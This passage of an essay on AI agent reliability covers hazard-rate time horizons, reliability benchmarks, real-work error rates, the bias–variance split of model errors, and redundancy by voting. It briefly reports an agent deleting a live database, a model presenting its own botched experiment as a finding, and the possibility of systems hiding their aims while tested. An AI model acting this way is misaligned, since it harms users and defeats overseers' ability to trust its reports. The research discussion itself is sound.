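Nobody can read the instructions in 0.4 seconds, so the formula clearly fails for some very short tasks. The 31-second figure is doubtful for the same reason. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. If that ratio held here, 31 seconds would become about 10 minutes. The data don't show which curve is right. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible starting assumption, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them because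 measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough check against real work. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take about three hours, a constant hazard would put their 80% horizon at around 50 minutes. Naam estimates 16 minutes, which corresponds to a k of about 0.5. This inference rests on two coarse numbers, one of which Naam had to adjust, but it also suggests that k is below 1.

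How soon agents could become reliable depends heavily on k. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length 22 months after the 50% horizon does under constant hazard (k = 1), and about three years after with k = 0.6. To finish a year's human work 99% of the time, a system would need a 50% horizon of 69 years under constant hazard, or nearly 1,200 years with k = 0.6. A superintelligence might have such a horizon, or a different k, since the data don't determine k for machines of another design.

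### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A k below 1 in METR's data cannot show that agents settle into a task and start correcting themselves, because METR records only whether an agent passed or failed each whole task, not when it went wrong. Hamilton and Ord therefore infer the hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones.

Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, even if the error rate never changes within a task. Suppose an agent makes errors on 0.1% of steps in half of its tasks and on 1.9% in the other half, for an average of 1%. After 690 steps, 25% of the tasks are still free of errors, whereas a uniform 1% error rate would leave only 0.1%. Nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then, so the error rate among the remaining tasks is close to 0.1% per step.

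METR's data include both tasks that an agent completes every time and tasks that it fails every time. OpenAI's model GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64. Much of what looks like random failure is therefore due to differences between tasks.

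Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 8.7 minutes in the table falls inside the 2-to-30-minute plateau and the 31 seconds falls below it, so a smooth curve fitted mainly to longer tasks is a poor guide at those lengths.

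### What 23,392 runs show

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested how success changes with task length on a separate set of 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The study ran ten open-weight models three times per task in each of two setups, for a total of 23,392 runs. In the standard setup, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a human up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

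Khanal and colleagues describe this decline as "super-linear", meaning faster than pⁿ, but in their data success falls more slowly than pⁿ if length is measured in human time. Even if every task in the shortest group took the full 5 minutes, a 2-hour task would be 24 times as long. A constant hazard would then reduce the average success rate from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 0.763²⁴, or about 0.2%, on the longest, but the models achieved 52.1%. Averaging strong and weak models together exaggerates this gap, but the gap is also large for single models. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so a constant hazard would give at most 17% on the longest, but it achieved 79.8%.

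Khanal and colleagues reached their conclusion by treating tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours as four times as long as the shortest ones. On that assumption, the model Qwen3 30B should have succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks, but it succeeded on 22.2%. The longer tasks are actually at least six times as long, which lowers the predicted success rate to 19% or less.

The results are therefore consistent with a hazard that declines over the course of a task when measured in human time, but they don't establish that it declines with each step the agent takes, because some tasks that take a person a long time take an agent few steps. A document task that occupies a person for 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Scores with credit for partial completion barely fell in document processing, from 0.74 on the shortest tasks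 to 0.71 on the longest, but halved in software engineering, from 0.90 to 0.44.

Khanal and colleagues also looked at where runs failed. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. It failed about a third of the longest tasks overall, so most of those failures came before it had finished anything. This fits a hazard that is high at the start, but it would also happen if some of the tasks were too hard for the model.

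They interpret the early failures as evidence that an agent tends to persist in its mistakes. That may well be true, but persistence would not make success fall faster than pⁿ, which is already the success rate of an agent that never recovers from its first mistake.

### Why repair matters more than a low error rate

When errors go unrepaired, a lower error rate only postpones failure. At a 1% error rate per step, an agent's chance of success falls to half after 69 steps. Halving the rate to 0.5% doubles this to about 138 steps, but the chance still falls towards zero as the task gets longer.

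Repair can stop the fall. Imagine an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps, but has a 20% chance at each later step of noticing the error and undoing it. In a long task, the agent soon reaches a balance at which new errors appear as often as it removes old ones. If e is the error rate and r the repair rate, the chance that its work contains an error at any given moment settles at

e ÷ (e + r) = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%

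The agent that can repair its errors has about a 95% chance of ending with correct work, whether the task takes 100 steps or 100,000. An agent with a tenth of the error rate that can't repair its errors does better only on tasks shorter than about 50 steps.

Current agents have some ability to correct themselves, but Khanal and colleagues found signs that it is limited. They measured "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and, for instance, keeps repeating nearly the same action. DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks, although it was one of the best models overall. They think that stronger models attempt more ambitious plans and sometimes lose track of them. With a notepad for important observations, six of the ten models did worse on long tasks and none did clearly better.

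Splitting long tasks into short ones, as Khanal and colleagues recommend, helps if something checks each piece so that the agent can redo the ones that failed. Without checks, four short tasks at DeepSeek V3's success rate of 92.9% have only a 74% chance of all succeeding, which is lower than its success rate on the longest tasks. With a perfect check and one retry of each failed piece, the chance rises to 98%. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, but GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, which shows that it often is not. Having several copies of a model vote on each step, another way to catch errors, depends on the same assumption.

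To repair an error, the agent must also be able to detect it and undo the damage. A programmer can run tests and restore an earlier version of a file, but when the Replit assistant deleted a live database, the harm was done before anyone could check its work. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps and one error in 100 is beyond repair, irreparable errors occur on 0.01% of steps. After about 6,900 steps, the agent has a 50% chance of having made at least one, however well it repairs its other errors.

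## Whether more capable models make fewer errors

If every kind of error became rarer as models grew more capable, irreparable errors would become rarer too. Average scores on AI tests have climbed, but an average can't show whether an agent gives warning before it fails, or how much damage the failure does. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

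Rabanser and colleagues ran the models as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found faults in the rest, such as wrong answer keys.

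Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the developers allowed it, but results still varied. One cause is rounding, which can change because chips may add numbers in a different order when a server is busy. The models then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each instruction, with changed data formats, and with a 20% probability of injected faults such as failed logins.

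The study has twelve measurements in four groups:

| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Results, actions and costs across the five runs |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy with faults, new formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate when it will fail? | The confidence it states after each task, compared with the result |
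| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks with violations, multiplied by their average severity |

The first three dimensions count equally towards an overall reliability score.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of its outcomes as

(2p − 1)²

and average the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.8² = 0.64. The score is 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails.

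The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². Estimating p from only five runs makes the scores slightly too high. A fair coin toss would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Two other measures distinguish succeeding at a task sometimes from succeeding every time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For example, two agents could both be right 90% of the time, but agent A has a 90% chance on every task, while agent B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth.

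| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Someone who can check each result and try again would prefer agent A, while someone who wants to leave the agent unattended would prefer agent B, after learning which tasks to keep away from it. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the online dashboard for the study, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for all models, so real agents have at least some of agent A's inconsistency.

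### What improved in two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured customer service tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to fail.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. But a calibrated agent may still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If an agent says it is 80% sure after every task and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which fifth of the work to check. Rabanser and colleagues measure this ability, called discrimination, by pairing successes with failures and counting how often the agent was more confident in the success. Discrimination has generally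 improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse at it than older ones.

The newest models also break rules much less often, and each company's most capable models follow them best. The rules on τ-bench forbid unauthorized changes and wrong payments. They also require the agent to verify customers' identities and resist attempts to get around the airline's policies. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violations.

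Most violations on τ-bench were of low or moderate severity, but the study provides little evidence about rare disasters. It scores a low-severity violation as 0.25 points, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. In real life, exposing customers' private data could easily do more than four times as much harm as a minor violation. The study also ran each model only 130 times under normal conditions, five times on each of 26 tasks. If a model committed a high-severity violation once in 1,000 runs, there would be only a 12% chance of seeing it.

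Most models handled technical faults and changed formats well. Surprisingly, many had more trouble with reworded instructions. For example, an agent may act differently when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", even though the two requests mean the same thing. The latest models are modestly better at handling rewording.

Consistency improved least. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their runs vary more. The scoring may also contribute, since an agent that always fails a task is rated perfectly consistent at it. A model with a 10% chance of success scores 0.64, the same as one with a 90% chance.

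### Could enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as independent of capability. In their view, a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be very reliable at the tasks within its range. This is their answer to the objection that a model that never failed would not need a separate reliability score.

The objection is partly right about consistency. Outcome consistency must eventually rise if accuracy keeps rising, because outcomes can vary less. It is lowest when an agent's failures are spread evenly over all tasks, as with agent A, but even then an agent with 95% accuracy scores at least 0.81, and one with 99% accuracy at least 0.96.

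High accuracy does not guarantee good results on the other dimensions. A model could get 99% of tasks right with the standard wording and do much worse when the same tasks are reworded. High accuracy also does not limit how much harm the remaining errors do.

The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each model used only one set of supporting software per benchmark, though a different set might have changed its reliability. Safety violations were judged by a language model, which can also make mistakes. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since surpassed. The dashboard's published findings cover the same 24 months and name no newer models. Evidence about newer models comes mainly from companies that tried them on their own work.

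### Errors in real work

OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains in capability, but the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that failed or needed help fell by less than a third, from 77% to 54%.

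Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the same period. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

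OpenAI's count of successes also includes tasks in which a human intervened. In a similar analysis in September, OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes and left out uncertain ones. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An agent that succeeds after a researcher corrects it may be very useful, but its success is no evidence that it would be safe to leave unsupervised.

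The total number of errors can grow even while the error rate falls. The Rundown AI reports that by October, OpenAI's agents were working an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, after an elevenfold increase. If the agents had halved their errors per hour during that increase, they would still have made five and a half times as many errors in total.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the models by the standards that apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised the same work from a person.

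In one of these mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a budget of text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader could have accepted that finding if nobody had checked the experiment.

A later round of the same test included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the standard for employees. The test may understate progress, though, since removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score. By October, Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

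### Weaker judgement where feedback is slow

Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. METR found a similar difference in its November update, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

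The likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best when a program can check the result at once. A computer can run code in seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was good may take months. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton study, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

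Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that four more years of current trends would probably make it superhuman at many of them. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Neither the Epoch nor the METR result refutes him, because a low score at one point in time doesn't measure the rate of improvement.

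Models also make errors in work that is easy to check. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A model that can do research mathematics can still make a sign error, but mathematicians have reliable ways to find such mistakes, and this one took a day to find.

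### Do benchmarks overstate what agents can do?

Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can check, so they may make agents look more reliable than they are. This matters to forecasters who rely on them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

Naam argues that these extrapolations are badly wrong because they imply far longer 80% time horizons than he infers from OpenAI's and Google's internal data, and he says the gap is widening. He discusses the objections that the capability index he used to convert between models may be unsuitable, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and that some real tasks are impossible.

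If a fifth of the tasks that researchers delegate were impossible, for example because the necessary data didn't exist, even a perfect agent's success rate would be only 80%. METR's tasks largely avoid this problem because people have completed most of them.

However, OpenAI's own figures suggest that impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours would rise from 46% to 54% when only possible tasks were counted. With a constant hazard rate, their 80% horizon on possible tasks would be a little over an hour, compared with Naam's benchmark-based figure of more than six hours. Even if 40% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would be only about two and a half hours.

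The objection about Anthropic is harder to assess. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Outsiders cannot tell from the published part whether Anthropic's agents are more reliable at everyday work than OpenAI's.

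His claim that the gap is widening depends on how fast agents improve at real work. If the hazard rate is constant, OpenAI's figures for March and October imply that its agents' 50% horizon roughly doubled in seven months. If the hazard rate falls during a task as Hamilton estimated for typical agents (k = 0.6), the horizon roughly tripled, doubling every four and a half months. METR's trend is a doubling every 3.6 months. Agents therefore seem to be improving more slowly at real work than on METR's tasks, but perhaps not by much. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed.

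### Which errors fall and which lag

More capable models fail less often on well-defined tasks, are better calibrated and break fewer rules. Their consistency has lagged, as have their judgement and their ability to recognize their own mistakes in open-ended work. Rabanser and colleagues think calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately trained models for them. If so, consistency may also improve once developers train for it, and its slow progress so far would not be evidence of a permanent limit.

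Errors that people struggle to recognize are harder to train away. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model's remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, and OpenAI's sign error shows that simple mistakes still happen, but the impression fits the results from Epoch and METR. If the pattern continued to superintelligence, a growing share of the remaining errors would be in work that people could not easily check, and a falling count of known errors would become weaker evidence that the system was safe.

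## Random errors and systematic errors

Random errors are easier to catch than systematic ones because they vary from run to run. Repeating a task may avoid a random error, and disagreement between the runs is a sign that something is wrong. A systematic error recurs on every run, so repeating the task produces the same wrong result, and the agreement makes that result look more trustworthy.

### Bias and variance

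Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with a formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose three models answer the same multiple-choice question many times, and the right answer is A:

| Model | A (right) | B | C | D | Error rate | Bias² | Variance |
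|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mostly B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Scattered | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

These figures use squared differences, scaled so that bias² and variance add up to the error rate. The variance is then half the chance that two runs give different answers. For the scattered model that chance is 72%, so its variance is 0.36.

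The "mostly B" and scattered models are wrong equally often. But if each answers 100 times and we take its most common answer, the scattered model will almost always be right and the "mostly B" model will almost always be wrong. Majority voting removes scatter, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other.

Real models make both kinds of error. *ReFlect* (2026) reports that two open-weight models, when reasoning step by step, gave the same wrong answer on all three runs for about 21% of the problems they got wrong. With a system that passed problems to program code, this rose to 31% and 25%, because the same code gives the same wrong result every time.

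### The "hot mess" experiments

Which kind of error will dominate as AI becomes more capable? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, research from an Anthropic fellowship programme, tried to measure this. They define a model's error-incoherence on a set of questions as

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

A value of 0 means all the error is systematic, and a value of 1 means it is all random. The main results compare probabilities on a logarithmic scale instead of squaring differences, but both methods showed similar patterns.

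The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the science and general knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt changed between attempts, so the variance includes both sensitivity to the prompt and chance in the model's choice of words.

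The random share of error rose with the length of the models' reasoning, or with the number of actions they took, on every kind of task. The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a measure of difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share of error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share tended to rise with model size, but the trend was noisy. The share also rose with model size on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

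Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. The variance, which is the random part of the error, was inversely proportional to the size of the group, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent usually can't average its actions like this, because it can't reset the world and try again.

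They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the goal. They trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

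This inference is weak evidence about wrong goals. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the smaller models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had another aim. The models also always chose their most likely output, so the variance in this experiment measures the spread across starting points rather than across repeated attempts from the same one. A model that failed from one starting point would fail in the same way every time it started there, so repeating the task would not help.

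### A larger share of fewer errors

The random share of errors can rise even as the number of random errors falls. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions out of 100, and is right 80% of the time on the other 60. It makes 12 random errors per 100 answers on average, out of 52 errors in all. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to only 5 of the questions, and is right 90% of the time on the other 95. It makes 9.5 random errors on average, out of 14.5 in all. The random share rises from 23% to 66%, although the larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds.

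In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue that this effect alone could produce the trend on hard questions. They ran made-up answers through the code released by Hägele and colleagues. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1, the maximum for error-incoherence, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. Both models scatter equally, departing from their usual answer once in nine runs, but the second scores lower because its total error is eight times as large. Using squared differences doesn't remove the problem, since the scores are then about 0.89 and 0.11.

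Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The results on GPQA were similar.

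The two papers disagree more about terminology than about the data. Hägele and colleagues accept that both bias (systematic error) and variance (random error) fall as models grow, and say they mainly care about what share of the error each makes up. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster. But to judge whether a machine's errors are tolerable, we need to know how many random errors remain, and we can't work that out from the shares alone.

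Random errors sometimes fall faster than systematic ones as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models of different sizes short questions about science and trivia, and sampled 15 further answers whenever a model was wrong. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, while errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples stayed about as common or became slightly more so. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that the random share of errors fell on easy questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that the repeated errors may come partly from popular misconceptions in the training data, which a larger model would not necessarily correct.

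The repeated errors were also hard to detect. A standard method that treats disagreement between samples as a sign of error detected them about as well as random guessing, or worse. Tan and colleagues got better results by adding evidence from a second model, because different models often failed on different questions. However, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that models that agree can still share a mistake.

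### Does long reasoning scatter the answers?

The link between long reasoning and random error is harder to dismiss. Models reason longer on harder questions, so comparing different questions can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. Random error made up a much larger share of the total error in the longer runs, though accuracy was about the same in both groups. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions.

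This comparison largely answers the objection about a shrinking total. If accuracy is about the same in both groups, the random share can't have risen just because the model made fewer errors, so the longer runs did scatter more.

However, the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the scatter. A long argument may make more of the options look plausible than a short one can because of how the question is built. A model may also reason for longer on the runs in which it becomes unsure. In either case, longer reasoning would accompany the scatter without causing it.

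Another experiment in the paper supports this doubt. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved and the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself made errors more random, the share should have risen. Hägele and colleagues think that larger budgets may help models correct mistakes, which could hide a harmful effect of length. They don't know how the companies implement these budgets, so the experiment can't settle whether length has that effect.

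In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off in the same two Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, for both models and on all five sets of questions. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, the share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%.

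Reasoning therefore left fewer errors but made them more alike. This is consistent with the within-question comparison, because error-incoherence counts switches between right and wrong answers, while Althoubi looked only at whether the wrong answers agreed with one another. But his result makes it risky to assume that errors after long reasoning will cancel out.

The cause matters for predictions about superintelligence. If long tasks make a system's behaviour more random regardless of its ability, a superintelligence that worked for months would be prone to random errors. If long reasoning is mainly a sign of uncertainty, a superintelligence would be prone to random errors only on tasks that were hard for it.

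### Industrial accidents and wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues think their results suggest that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine, for example, an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

This has some merit, since copies of a system that go wrong in different directions are less likely to work together towards a harmful end than copies that share the same wrong aim. But it is hard to infer behaviour in the world from answers on a test, and critics have challenged that inference on several grounds.

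One objection is that "incoherence" normally means self-contradiction or self-defeating behaviour, which error-incoherence doesn't measure. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is random, but it makes so few errors that it could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that gives the same output to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The objection is correct, and Hägele and colleagues have since renamed their measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". The within-question comparison uses the same measure, so it doesn't answer the objection.

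Graham and colleagues add that a coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. So they wrote 175 questions with one clear reading and either high stakes or an obviously better answer, and asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each question 20 times. On average, the models took the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question. The test detects only glaring contradictions, so this result doesn't prove that the models are coherent. It does detect severe incoherence, as in a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions.

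Error-incoherence may also combine several types of failure. An agent may forget an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or never look up a fact it needed. It may have all the relevant information but weigh it badly, for instance when two of its rules conflict. The within-question comparison can't distinguish these failures because it records only the final answer or the software tests passed. Researchers could separate them by repeating the forgotten instruction just before the decision, or by inviting the agent to ask for more information, and seeing which failures disappear.

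This matters because the same cause can have different effects each time. Suppose an agent forgets on every run that it must not touch a live database, and then does something different each time. Its error would count as largely random, but running it again would not solve the problem.

The most serious gap concerns wrong goals. To measure bias, Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a known right answer, and they believe their tasks rewarded the intended behaviour. They warn that if developers train a system towards a badly chosen target, the resulting systematic error could dominate as other errors shrink. Another criticism in the LessWrong post is that the paper largely ignores systems that hide their real aims. A system that behaved well whenever it was tested would show no bias in these experiments, however harmfully it behaved later.

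Even if we could reliably forecast that most errors would be random, we would still know little about which errors do the most harm. In the imaginary fleet that makes one €10 million error a day among 999 cheap ones, the cheap errors could all be random and the expensive one systematic. If every agent met the situation that triggers the expensive error on the same day, each would make the same €10 million mistake.

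## Building a reliable system from unreliable parts

Several agents can be more reliable than one if they make their mistakes on different occasions, because the ones that are right can outvote the ones that are wrong. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the limits of this idea in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). Computers at the time ran on vacuum tubes that often burned out. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) write in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* that enough redundancy can drive a circuit's chance of error to zero, even if every part sometimes gives a wrong output.

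The simplest version is a vote among three components that answer the same yes-or-no question. Suppose each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two components fail, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three fail, which has probability e³. Together these give

chance of a wrong majority = 3e² − 2e³

Three components can vote on a yes-or-no question, with the majority deciding the answer. If their errors are independent and each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, roughly a thirtieth as often as one component. But if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time, so voting makes the system less reliable than one component.

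The formula also holds only if the device counting the votes never fails. If that device too is wrong 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single component. Von Neumann therefore carried each signal on a large bundle of wires and, instead of relying on one counter, held many small votes within the bundle after every stage so that errors could not build up.

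This works only if the parts are already fairly good. In a long chain of three-way votes, vote counters that are wrong more than one time in six add errors faster than the votes remove them, until the signal is no better than a coin toss. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because, to get acceptable reliability, he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

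### When failures share a cause

Suppose that a tenth of each component's failures have a cause that affects every component at once, such as a power cut. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Each component still fails 1% of the time, 0.9% on its own and 0.1% along with all the others, and voting corrects only the separate failures.

| Number of voters | Wrong majority if failures are independent | Wrong majority if a tenth of failures are shared |
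|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 0.100% |

Adding more voters can never bring the error rate below 0.1%. Removing half of the shared causes would help more, because three voters would then be wrong only 0.07% of the time.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to get a language model through 1,048,575 steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves. When they had to write out the whole solution on their own, the best models of the time usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

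Their system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh copy of the model. The copy receives only a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so a long history of earlier moves can't confuse it. It returns the next move and the new position.

Several copies answer the same question until one answer leads every other by k votes. Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Any sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer k ahead has a mirror image, with every vote swapped, that ends with the right answer k ahead. The mirror image contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. It follows that

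chance that the right answer wins = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

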